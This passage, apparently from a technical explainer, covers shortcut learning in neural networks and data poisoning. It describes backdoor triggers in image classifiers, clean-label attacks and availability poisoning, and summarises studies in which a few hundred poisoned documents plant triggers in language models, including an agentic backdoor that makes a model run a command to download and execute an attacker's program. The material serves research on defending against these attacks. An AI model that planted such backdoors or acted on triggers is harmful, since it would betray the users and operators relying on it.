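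The team then built an image version, MNIST-CIFAR, by stacking a handwritten digit on a small photograph. One class always paired a 0 with a car, and the other always paired a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them scored 95.4% when trained on the vehicles alone.

In another experiment, the simple feature could predict only 95% of the labels, while each complex feature could predict all of them. Small networks still relied on the simple feature alone and scored 94% to 95% on new data. An extensive search over training settings didn't change this. Simplicity bias can therefore lower accuracy even on test data that resemble the training data, which one would not expect from the two-feature example.

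These are constructed datasets with a very wide gap in complexity, and the proof covers only a network with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data. Shah and colleagues conjecture that the same bias also explains reliance on backgrounds and other spurious patterns in real photographs. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) points out that earlier measures of the bias all depend on carefully controlled datasets. It also cites evidence that a preference for simple functions helps networks generalise, so removing the bias altogether would probably do harm.

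*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) disputes part of the MNIST-CIFAR result. It reports that networks generally do respond to the photograph if one examines only the top-ranked components of what they have learned. If that is right, a network may contain usable information about the core feature even when that feature has no visible effect on its answers, which would help anyone repairing it.

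People show a similar preference. In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), 207 participants learned to sort pictures of bugs into good and bad. A single feature, such as wing shape, was enough to sort all but two of the bugs. The researchers also trained one small network per participant on the same sequence of pictures, and both the people and the networks showed a bias towards simple rules.

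### Gradient starvation

Gradient starvation is one explanation for why the sounder feature stays unlearned. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases in which a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one.

Once the shortcut lets the classifier get an example right with confidence, that example contributes almost nothing to further learning, including learning about the core feature. In the two-feature example, the step size $1/(1+e^{m})$ falls from 0.5 at the start of training to 0.0067 when the margin $m$ reaches 5. The core feature's weight is then only 0.5. Without the shortcut, the margin at that same weight would have been 0.5 and the step size 0.38, 56 times as large.

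Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, proved a version of this for neural networks. They write $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the strengths of two features in the training data, with $s_1$ the larger, and $z_2^*$ for the trained network's response to the weaker feature. Their theorem states that

$$\frac{d z_2^*}{d(s_1^2)} < 0$$

so strengthening the first feature reduces what the network learns of the second. The proof assumes two classes, two features whose learning affects each other, and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its weights. Practical networks don't meet the last condition, so the case for them rests on experiments.

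In one experiment, researchers trained a small network on points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the two classes, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. The researchers then shifted the points very slightly so that a straight line just fit between the classes, and the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods for reducing overfitting made no difference.

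They also proposed a remedy called spectral decoupling, which penalizes the square of the network's output, so that very confident scores raise the loss. They tested it on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. The digit's colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training images but only 10% of the test images. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a network that read every digit correctly would score only 75%. On the test images, an ordinary network scored 23.7%, a network with the penalty scored 68.4%, and one trained on grey images scored 73.0%.

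The researchers acknowledge that they used the test data to help choose the settings for this comparison, so a developer who doesn't know how the colours will change should expect worse results. On photographs of celebrities, a modified version of the penalty with four tuned settings raised accuracy on blond men, who made up 0.85% of the training images, from 40% to 83%, while overall accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%.

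The penalty did not stop the network from using colour. When the researchers blanked out the digits and left only the colours, the networks with and without the penalty both scored 9.4%, so both followed the misleading colour nearly every time. The network with the penalty did better on complete images because it had also learned the shapes and was less confident about the colours, so the shapes could outweigh them.

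### Predictive features and easy ones

The factor of three in the worked example represents availability, which is how easily a network can extract a feature from the input. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish availability from predictivity, the share of labels the feature gets right. To vary the two independently, they generated inputs of 100 numbers that mixed a core feature with a shortcut, and multiplied the shortcut by a larger factor to make it more available. They compared each trained network with the statistically best classifier, which uses the shortcut only as far as it helps.

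When the shortcut was far more available, networks relied on it too much even when it predicted 85% of the labels and the core feature predicted 90%. Deeper networks showed more of this bias. Networks also relied too much on the less predictive shape in images of a coloured circle and a coloured square when that shape covered four times as much of the picture as the other.

The experiments with photographs used Waterbirds, a dataset for telling water birds from land birds, in which the background usually matches the bird. The bird alone was enough to predict 99% of the labels. As the researchers made the background more predictive in training, accuracy on birds in front of a mismatched background fell much faster than it would for the best classifier. Making the bird larger, removing parts of the background or taking away its colour all helped.

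Their theory gives a rule for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero. Let $a$ be a feature's availability and $\mu$ the distance of each class average from zero in standard deviations; $\mu$ rises with predictivity. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product $a\mu$. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a $\mu$ of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04, so under this rule the network is more sensitive to the weaker predictor once it is more than about 1.24 times as available. The rule doesn't give the size of the bias, and its derivation relies on several approximations.

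The same study found that linear models have hardly any bias of this kind, which seems to contradict the worked example. The results probably differ because the worked example has no exceptions, meaning training examples in which the shortcut points the wrong way. With even a few exceptions, the weights with the widest margin across the whole training set would ignore the shortcut completely, and long enough training would approach those weights. The linear models of Hermann and colleagues were trained on many exceptions and had no other inputs they could use to memorise them.

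Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, studied a linear model that can memorise the training examples where a shortcut fails. Each input contained a core feature equal to the label, a shortcut ten times as large that agreed with the label 90% of the time, and 298 numbers of noise. A logistic regression trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly, but it scored under 40% on test data in which the shortcut agreed with the label only 10% of the time, where guessing would have scored 50%.

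The model used the shortcut for the 90% of examples where it worked and memorised the rest by their noise. Memorising them takes only small weights because two long lists of random numbers are nearly uncorrelated. Weights that match the noise in one exception raise that example's margin in proportion to the number of noise values, but they change the other examples' margins only in proportion to the square root of that number. With 298 values, the ratio is about 298 to 17. Relying on the shortcut and memorising the exceptions therefore takes smaller weights than relying on the core feature, and gradient descent tends to reach the solution with smaller weights.

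Puli and colleagues blame this preference for the widest margin and propose loss functions that push every example towards the same margin instead. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, argue that the margin is only part of the cause. They analyse a linear network trained on data that form clusters, such as water birds on water and water birds on land. If the cluster centres are at right angles to each other, the influence of cluster $k$ on the trained network has the size

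$$\frac{\pi_k \lVert\mu_k\rVert}{\bar\sigma^2 + \pi_k\lVert\mu_k\rVert^2}$$

where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\lVert\mu_k\rVert$ is the distance of its centre from zero, and $\bar\sigma^2$ is the average variance within the clusters. Take two clusters at a distance of 1, with 45% and 5% of the data. If the variance is 1, their influences are 0.31 and 0.05. If it is 0.01, they are 0.98 and 0.83. The common cluster dominates only when the examples within clusters vary a lot, as photographs do.

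The formula applies to a squared-error loss. Lim and colleagues also show in theory that shortcuts can still dominate a linear network when the loss controls the margin. They find similar patterns in ResNet-18, a common image network. When a convolutional network is trained on images of digits with a small patch in the corner, the parts of its output that it learns fastest respond mainly to the patch.

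Neither controlling the margin nor penalising large outputs would change the 90% in the worked example. All its inputs lie along the direction $(1, 3)$, so any loss that depends only on the score and the label moves the weights along that direction. To separate the two features, a developer needs at least one example in which they disagree, such as a cleansed sample, or some other information about which is which.

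More data of the same kind can also help, but only up to a point. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as finding the shortest description of the training labels. The length of a description is the number of bits needed to state the rule, plus the bits needed to correct its mistakes:

$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

Here $L(p)$ is the length of the rule $p$, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $D(p)$ is the average correction per example. Suppose a background rule takes 100 bits and needs 0.5 bits of correction per example, while a bird rule takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.1. The bird rule gives the shorter total description once $N$ exceeds 2,500. A third rule, 5,100 bits long, also uses obscure signs of where each picture came from and needs no correction. It gives the shortest description once $N$ exceeds 40,000, but it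 may fail on pictures from anywhere else.

These figures are invented, but Marty and colleagues report that networks trained on coloured digits with hidden watermarks moved from one kind of feature to the next as the theory predicts. The theory also implies that no amount of data helps if the shortcut is simpler than the core feature and predicts every training label, because a rule based on the shortcut makes no training errors to correct.

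### BlockMNIST and feature leakage

On BlockMNIST, a network might seem to have learned a feature that predicts nothing. Besides input gradients, Shah and colleagues tried five other attribution methods, which score each pixel for its importance to the network's answer. All of them highlighted the uninformative null block as well as the digit.

However, the networks classified 99.99% of test images correctly, and blacking out the null block left their answers unchanged on almost every image, so they were not using it. Because the digit can appear in either position, the networks probably have to respond to digit-like strokes in both. Adding part of a stroke to the null block would then change the output, even though the lines already there have no effect. An input gradient measures the effect of such changes.

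The researchers tested this explanation with a second version of the dataset, in which the digit was always at the top, and the highlighting of the lower block disappeared. They also proved, for a simplified dataset and an idealised, infinitely wide network, that a classifier with the widest possible margin can have equally large gradients everywhere the signal could appear and zero gradients where it never appears. Adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

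An attribution map therefore cannot prove that a network relies on a pattern. On photographs, a map can even rank less important pixels above more important ones. Shah and colleagues ranked the pixels of CIFAR-10 images by input gradient, kept only the highest-ranked or lowest-ranked pixels, and trained new networks on those. When they kept fewer than about 40% of the pixels, the networks trained on the lowest-ranked pixels were more accurate. Removing a pattern and checking whether the network's answer changes is a more direct test.

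These experiments do not support Yang and colleagues' stronger sense of "feature leakage". A repair that makes the map of a BlockMNIST image look cleaner may not have removed any dependence.

### Superposition

Adversarially non-robust features, the faint kind that Ilyas and colleagues studied, may also arise from the way networks store features. A layer with 20 units outputs 20 numbers, so it has room for 20 features whose directions are all at right angles. In superposition, the layer stores more than 20 features by letting their directions overlap slightly. This usually does little harm, because most features are absent from any one input and the overlaps seldom add up.

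An attacker can make small overlaps between features add up. Suppose one feature's direction has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 50 others. Activating one of the others at a strength of 0.1 adds only 0.01 to the first feature, which the network can filter out, but activating all 50 at that strength adds 0.5. The necessary change to the image would look like noise to a person because the 50 features are unrelated.

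Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 units and then try to reconstruct them. Such a model stores more features when each is rarely active, which increases superposition. They trained 30 models with different rates of feature activity and found that models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to small perturbations, although vulnerability dipped where the models stored features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so in these toy models superposition and vulnerability affect each other.

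The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet count a real network's features or control its superposition. Gorton and Lewis compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-18 using sparse autoencoders, which are trained to approximate a layer's output with a small number of active features. The approximation was more accurate for the adversarially trained networks, as expected if they had less superposition. Adversarial images also activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images in the last stage of the network. These results suggest that adversarial training affects superposition, but the evidence that superposition makes networks vulnerable comes from the toy models.

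*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) also uses toy models and offers an explanation for the effect of adversarial training. Elimadi defined 30 of the 100 features as robust, with values of up to 6, and the other 70 as non-robust, with values of at most 0.2. Adversarially trained models dropped exactly the 70 non-robust features at all four levels of activity tested, including two at which ordinary models kept every feature. With fewer features to store, the adversarially trained models needed less superposition.

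The design nearly guarantees this result. At the published settings, an attacker may change the input by a total of roughly 1, about five times the largest value a weak feature can take, so a model under attack gains little from storing such a feature. Elimadi also chose the four levels from the range in which the adversarially trained models drop more features than ordinary ones. The models have no labels to predict, so "non-robust" here means only "weak". The study does not test whether image classifiers discard useful but fragile features in the same way.

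A coloured patch is large and easy to detect, so a network could rely on it even if every feature had its own direction. Superposition therefore would not explain why a network relies on the patch rather than a lesion.

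## How do a few poisoned samples plant a trigger?

A network tends to rely on a pattern that is easy to detect and predicts the training labels well. The skin patches had both properties by accident, but an attacker can add a pattern that has them on purpose. The attacker picks a small share of the training images, adds the same pattern to each and changes their labels to one target class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so poisoning 1% of them gives 500 images with, say, a red square and the label "airplane". Hardly any other image has a red square in that place, so the square predicts "airplane" almost perfectly.

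### What training does with the poisoned samples

A small change to the two-feature classifier of the previous section shows what happens next. Let the core feature $c$ be $+1$ or $-1$, matching the true class, and let $t$ be 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. The attacker's target label is $+1$, so a poisoned sample is an input of class $-1$ with the trigger and the label $+1$. The score is $w_c c + w_t t$, which gives the margins

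$$m_{\text{clean}} = w_c, \qquad m_{\text{poisoned}} = w_t - w_c$$

The margins on both groups are positive only if the trigger's weight is larger than the core feature's. Long training moves the weights toward the ratio that gives the widest margin on both groups, $w_t = 2w_c$. The table uses $w_c = 5$ and $w_t = 10$.

| Input | From the core feature | From the trigger | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
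| True class +1, no trigger | 5 | 0 | 5 | +1 (correct) |
| True class −1, no trigger | −5 | 0 | −5 | −1 (correct) |
| True class −1, with trigger | −5 | 10 | 5 | +1 (the attacker's label) |

The attack always succeeds, yet clean accuracy is 100%. Because $t$ is zero on a clean input, the trigger's weight has no effect there, however large it is.

The example also suggests why a few samples can be enough. Clean samples do not contain the trigger, so they leave $w_t$ unchanged. They raise $w_c$, which makes the network increasingly wrong about the poisoned samples. Gradient descent responds most to samples with a high loss, so the poisoned samples keep raising $w_t$ until the trigger outweighs the core feature.

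### Patches and blends

The simplest trigger is a patch that replaces a few pixels. Gu and colleagues tested a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner of MNIST digits, where the images are normally always dark. They tried all 90 ways of making a network mistake one digit for another. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the network gave the attacker's label to at least 99.91% of the digits with the pixel.

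In another version, the pixel was meant to make the network read each digit as the next one, so that a 3 became a 4. The network gave the intended wrong answer more than 99% of the time. To do this, it had to recognise the digit and then change its answer, since linking the pixel to one class would not have been enough.

Some first-layer filters in the MNIST networks responded specifically to the trigger. Gu and colleagues found no such filters in the road-sign networks, but three groups of units in the last convolutional layer were active only when the trigger was present. They think these networks built up a detector over several layers because signs, and the squares on them, appear at many sizes and angles. Anyone repairing a network by editing one layer therefore has to work out which one.

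Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, made the trigger harder to see by mixing it into the whole image:

$$x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $k$ is the trigger image and $\alpha$ is the blend ratio. If a pixel has a brightness of 100 in the photograph and 250 in the trigger, a ratio of 0.2 changes it to 130 and a ratio of 0.02 changes it to 103. The attacker can use a faint blend in the training set, where someone might inspect the images, and a stronger one after the model is deployed.

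One attack targeted a face recogniser trained on about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. The attackers added 115 training images, each blended with a random-noise trigger at a ratio of 0.2. The attack succeeded on 54% of new faces blended at the same ratio and 97% of those blended at 0.5. Accuracy on clean images was 97.82%, compared with 97.83% for a network without the backdoor.

The number of poisoned images needed depended heavily on the pattern. When the team pasted faint purple sunglasses onto the faces in 57 training images, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. Black-framed reading glasses needed about ten times as many images, perhaps because they cover less of the face. In *SoK*, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) trained 11,120 backdoored image classifiers and found that the size of a patch influenced success more than the share of poisoned images did. Both results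 fit the previous section's account, in which networks favour features that are easy to extract.

### Triggers with correct labels

Anyone checking the data might notice a frog labelled "airplane". In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so every label is correct. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) found in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* that this hardly works on its own. Even with the trigger on a quarter of the target class's images, the success rate passed 50% for only one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes.

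This is because a poisoned sample in the worked example now has $c = +1$ and a margin of $w_c + w_t$, so the core feature is enough to classify it. The maximum-margin weights give the trigger zero weight.

Turner and colleagues therefore made the poisoned images harder to classify. For each image, they searched for the small perturbation that most increased the loss of a separate, adversarially trained network, applied it, then added the trigger. Their $L_2$ limit on the perturbation was more than twice the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used, but the images they inspected still matched their labels. With 75 such images out of 50,000, the attack's success rate passed 50% for half the classes.

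Two checks support their explanation. When they removed the trigger from the poisoned training images, the network's loss on those images was high throughout training, so it was relying on the trigger to classify them. They also replaced the perturbation with random noise. A little noise strengthened the attack, but a lot weakened it. A heavily blurred or noisy image has few core features left, so the network can learn a weak link to the trigger, which the features in a clear photograph later override. The perturbed images instead contained features of a wrong class, so the network had to learn a link strong enough to outweigh them.

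Random flips and crops, which are ordinary training practice, can also disrupt a trigger. They made a patch in one corner almost useless. A patch in all four corners survived, and the attack then worked better than it did without them.

*Narcissus* (2022) later reduced what the attacker needs to know. Its clean-label attack needs only examples from the target class and poisons 0.05% of the training set. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) still describes clean-label attacks in general as less effective than attacks that change labels, and as needing more poisoned samples. Both approaches remain in use. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) treats them as the two main families and covers newer clean-label attacks on video and on several target classes at once. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) concerns backdoors in pretrained image networks that become active when a user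 fine-tunes the network, which is a problem for repair because fine-tuning is also a common repair method.

### Why ordinary testing misses the fault

Test images normally lack the trigger, so the units that detect it stay inactive. The network still needs the core features, because they are the only way to classify the 99% of training images without the trigger. In the skin photographs, by contrast, patches are common enough among the benign images that the network can classify much of that class without learning what a benign lesion looks like.

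Turner and colleagues poisoned all 5,000 images of a class. The network then relied completely on the trigger to recognise that class and misclassified every clean test image of it. When they poisoned a smaller share of the images, they saw no effect on clean accuracy.

Poisoned samples could still do harm by pulling the weights away from the best values for clean data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, show why this harm can be small. If the loss on clean data is smooth and has a proper minimum, the weights move in proportion to $\varepsilon$, the poisoned share of the data. The loss on clean data rises only in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$, because its slope is zero at the minimum. Cutting the poisoned share from 10% to 1% would then make this increase 100 times smaller.

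The square is only a rough guide to real networks. When Halder and colleagues trained language models on randomly corrupted text, the damage followed a power of $\varepsilon$ that was not a whole number and that changed with model size and training time. They studied general loss of quality and did not plant triggers.

### A trigger is one more feature

*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that a trigger is simply another feature in the data and need not look unusual. It therefore considers many defences mistaken in treating poisoned samples as outliers, meaning data points that differ statistically from the rest.

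In one backdoor experiment, researchers generated images of hats, pasted them onto some of the cats in the ImageNet training set and left the labels unchanged. A network trained on this set was more likely to classify a picture of something else as a cat when they added a hat to it. Hats already occur in ImageNet, a cat can wear a hat, and every label is correct, so it is hard to say why a defence should flag these pictures and not, for example, pictures of dogs on grass.

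Patterns can also act as triggers when nobody has changed the training data to plant them. ImageNet has a class for tennis balls, and pasting a small tennis ball into a picture of something else can make an ordinary network classify the picture as a tennis ball. Khaddaj and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 images made networks more likely to classify them as deer.

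The tennis ball is the weaker example, since a picture with a tennis ball pasted into it does contain a tennis ball. The hat has nothing to do with being a cat, and only the training data link the two. Both examples illustrate that planted and natural features cannot be told apart from the data alone. Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that no defence can find triggers without assuming something about the data or the attack. They base this on the examples and on the lack of any formal description of natural images, not on a general impossibility theorem.

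The same limit applies to repair. A network's weights and training data do not show which of its features are unwanted, so the repairer has to supply that information, for example with a pair of clean and corrupted samples.

### Measuring the strength of a feature

Khaddaj and colleagues then looked for an assumption tied to what makes an attack work. They define a feature $\phi$ as a yes-or-no function of the input, such as "contains cat ears", and its support $\Phi(S)$ as the set of examples in the training set $S$ that have the feature. For a network trained on a subset $S'$, the margin $f(z;S')$ on example $z$ is the network's raw score for the example's label minus its highest raw score for any other label. A poisoned example's label is the one the attacker gave it.

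The output function $g_\phi(k)$ is the average margin on examples with the feature when exactly $k$ training examples have it:

$$g_\phi(k) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\Phi(S)}\,\mathbb{E}_{S'}\Bigl[f(z;S')\;\Big|\;|\Phi(S')| = k,\ z\notin S'\Bigr]$$

The condition $z \notin S'$ leaves out networks that trained on $z$ itself. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more example:

$$s_\phi(k) = g_\phi(k+1) - g_\phi(k)$$

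A few more pictures of a rare dog breed quickly improve a network's answers on that breed, which makes the breed a strong feature, while sky is a weak feature because more pictures containing it change very little.

To estimate the strength of a trigger, researchers put a small red square on a random 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and labeled them all as one class. They then trained 100,000 networks, each on a different random half of the training set. Each half contained about 250 of the 500 poisoned images, though the number typically varied by about 11 either way. The researchers grouped the networks by this number and averaged the margins within each group. The average margin rose steadily with the number of poisoned training images when the networks were tested on images with the square, but did not change on clean images.

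This method works only if we already know which images have the feature. To search for an unknown trigger, the researchers used datamodels, which are linear formulas that predict a network's margin on one example from the images used to train the network. Each training image receives a weight for its influence on that example. The strength of a feature is roughly the average weight of the images that have it minus the average weight of the images that do not, averaged over examples with the feature. This estimate agreed well with the direct measurement.

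### The assumptions behind defences

Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defences by what they assume and describe how each assumption can fail.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean images produce clearly different outputs inside the network | An attacker who knows about the defence can design poisoned images that blend in |
| The trigger has a particular form, such as a small size | The hat has a different form and looks natural |
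| Poisoned images do not improve accuracy on clean images | Clean-label images may improve it |
| The natural features needed for good accuracy occur in more images than the attacker can poison | Some important features occur in only a few images |

They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature among all those that appear in the same number of training examples. They argue that an effective trigger has little influence on a network trained without poisoned samples and a lot on one trained with all of them, so its output function must rise steeply at some number of poisoned samples in between. If some natural feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to flag the planted one first. This may be true of the defence, but a trigger that works well without being the strongest feature would still harm the victim.

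They tested the assumption on eight CIFAR-10 attacks that poisoned between 1.5% and 10% of the training images. Using the true list of poisoned images, they estimated the trigger's strength at every training image. They then compared poisoned and clean images using the AUC, which here is the probability that a random poisoned image has a higher estimated strength than a random clean one. The AUC was at least 0.97 for seven of the eight attacks.

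The exception, with an AUC of 0.61, was an attack that changed the labels of 5% of the images. A random half of that set contained so many poisoned images that one more made no difference, so the measured strength was close to zero. Training networks on random subsets of 30% instead raised the AUC to 0.99. The output function rises steeply at some number of poisoned images, but a defender who does not know the poisoned share may measure it at the wrong number. The test is also indirect, because it compares the trigger's effect on poisoned and clean images, not the trigger with every other feature in the data.

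The resulting defence searches for groups of images that strongly reinforce one another, without using the true list. The researchers removed the 10% of images with the highest scores (20% for the exceptional attack) and trained a new network on the rest. Attack success rates fell from 16–99% to 0.8–3.6%. Clean accuracy fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points, probably in part because most of the removed images were clean.

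A rival defence, based on the assumption that training on poisoned images does not improve performance on clean ones, cut the success rate of six of the attacks to under 1%. Two clean-label attacks that used no adversarial perturbation still succeeded 10% and 26% of the time. The new defence did better on those two, but it requires training 100,000 networks, which took about a day on 16 graphics processors even with small networks and small images.

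### How many samples does an attacker need?

The image-classifier papers that Abad and colleagues surveyed mostly poisoned between 0.5% and 50% of the training set, but much less can be enough. Turner and colleagues needed only 75 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images (0.15%) to plant a patch trigger when they also changed the labels of those images. Chen and colleagues needed five images among about 600,000 to get one particular photograph of a face, and slight variations of it, recognized as another person every time, which is easier than making a pattern work on any face.

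Reporting poisoned samples as a percentage of the training set suggests that an attacker needs more of them when the set is larger. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 language models, which learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. The models were trained from scratch and had 600 million to 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). Each size was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, so larger models received more text, and the two smallest sizes were also trained on half and on twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each training set.

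Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The poisoning was meant to make the model write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. An attack counted as a success if perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, rose by more than 50 after the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, and perplexity rose by more than 200. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest models even though they had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

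Fine-tuning gave similar results. The team fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 training samples in total, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned ones to pass a success rate of 80%. They fitted this formula to the results:

$$\text{ASR} \approx \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where $n$ is the total number of samples and $\beta$ the number of poisoned ones. According to the formula, a success rate of 80% takes about 32 poisoned samples when $n$ is 1,000 and about 37 when it is 100,000. Both figures are lower than the counts in the experiments, so the formula is a better guide to the trend than to the exact number.

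The trend may arise because clean samples without the trigger do not reduce the trigger's weight, as in the worked example. Souly and colleagues add that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution by clean text. They tested only simple behaviours, and a more complicated one might need more poisoned samples.

Clean training after the poisoning weakened the backdoors at different speeds. In a 6.9-billion-parameter model partway through pretraining, the success rate of a language-switching trigger fell slowly over more than 1,700 training steps. How quickly it fell depended on how the researchers had mixed the poisoned samples into the data, even though every mixture had initially produced a success rate near 100%. In a fine-tuned model with a trigger for harmful requests, 100,000 clean samples brought the success rate close to zero.

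Samples that directly opposed the unwanted behaviour worked much faster. Training the poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo models on 100 samples that answered German questions in English cut the success rate to below 30%. A defender would have to know what the backdoor does to choose samples like these.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether backdoors from pretraining survive the full process that turns a model into an assistant, which Souly and colleagues had not tested. They studied models that carry out tasks by issuing computer commands. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned, and then put them through three stages of clean training. The trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", and the backdoor made a model respond by running a command that downloads and executes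 the attacker's program.

The backdoor was barely visible after pretraining. It appeared after clean fine-tuning taught the models the format of their task, and it survived the later stages. After the last stage, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, compared with 13.1% for the smallest model. A trigger made of rare characters worked on only 10.5% of prompts even in the largest model. On general benchmarks, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%.

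Hu and colleagues varied the share of poisoned text but kept the total amount of training text fixed, so they did not test whether the required number of documents is constant. Their 0.1% share was about 240 times as much poisoned text as the 250 documents in the earlier experiment. However, the largest model still issued the command on some prompts at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the amount in those 250 documents.

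## How can invisible changes to training images ruin a model?

Availability poisoning changes each training image by an amount too small to see and keeps its label correct, yet a network trained on these images fails on ordinary ones. "Availability" here refers to whether the data is usable, not to how easily a network can extract a feature. Researchers often call the perturbed images unlearnable examples. The attack usually requires changing nearly the whole training set, whereas a backdoor takes only a few poisoned samples and leaves accuracy on clean images almost unchanged.

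Most papers present the technique as protection. *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) mentions a company that collected more than three billion face images without consent to build commercial face recognition. People who post photographs could perturb them first, so that they look the same to friends but are useless for training. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) adds a commercial motive: a social media company could perturb its users' pictures to stop rivals from training on them. Some papers therefore call the person who perturbs the images the attacker, and others the defender. Here, that person is the poisoner, and the trainer is whoever trains a network on the perturbed images.

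### From relabelled images to a poisoned training set

In the fixed-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, a network trained on birds perturbed towards "cat" and relabelled "cat", and so on through the classes, got 43.7% of ordinary test images right. Nakkiran pointed out that this result implies a poisoning attack. Class names are only positions in a list, so renaming the classes throughout a training set changes nothing about the trained network except the names in its answers. Let $x^{y \to y+1}$ be an image of class $y$ perturbed towards the next class. Moving every label back by one place gives

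$$\text{train on } (x^{y\to y+1},\; y+1) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the network tends to answer } y \text{ for } x$$

$$\text{train on } (x^{y\to y+1},\; y) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the network tends to answer } y-1 \text{ for } x$$

In the second line, every label is correct. The perturbed birds are labelled "bird" but contain faint features of cats, so the network learns to link those features with "bird" and classifies an ordinary cat as a bird. It would give the neighbouring class's label for 43.7% of ordinary test images. Its accuracy would be 16.2%, because the same renaming makes the answers that matched the shifted labels correct. Both figures are deductions from the original results, not measurements on a new network.

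Fowl and colleagues perturbed every CIFAR-10 training image towards a fixed wrong class, with an $L_\infty$ limit of 8/255. A ResNet-18 trained on these images scored 7.25% on ordinary test images, compared with 94.56% after normal training. It confused the same pairs of classes that the perturbations had linked. Perturbations that pushed each image away from its own class, towards no class in particular, lowered accuracy to 6.25%. Both scores are below the 10% expected by chance. A poisoned network classified 99.99% of its perturbed training images correctly, but only 6.16% of the same images without the perturbations.

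Two controls support the explanation. Random noise of the same size left accuracy at 90.52%, so a small change to every image does little harm by itself. Relabeling each perturbed image with the class that the attacked network assigned to it raised accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%. The perturbations evidently contained useful features that the correct labels had associated with the wrong classes.

The choice of target matters more when there are many classes. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, untargeted perturbations reduced accuracy from 66.56% to 36.63%, and targeted ones to 1.45%. Fowl and colleagues suggest that untargeted attacks push many images towards the same few classes, so the perturbation predicts the label poorly and the network doesn't learn to use it.

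### Three ways to construct the perturbations

Yu and colleagues divide the methods into three groups. The most direct approach states the poisoner's goal as two nested problems:

$$\max_{\delta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\ell(f_\delta(x),\, y)\right] \quad\text{where}\quad f_\delta = \underset{f}{\arg\min} \sum_i \ell(f(x_i+\delta_i),\, y_i)$$

In the right-hand part, the trainer fits a network $f_\delta$ to the perturbed images by minimising the loss $\ell$. In the left-hand part, the poisoner looks for small perturbations $\delta$ that make this network's loss on ordinary images as large as possible. Solving this problem exactly is impractical because every change to the perturbations would require training the network again, so methods such as DeepConfuse and Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks (NTGA) solve it only approximately.

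Error-minimising noise has the simpler objective of making the training loss as small as possible. If the perturbation already brings the loss close to zero, the result is much like gradient starvation, but deliberately caused.

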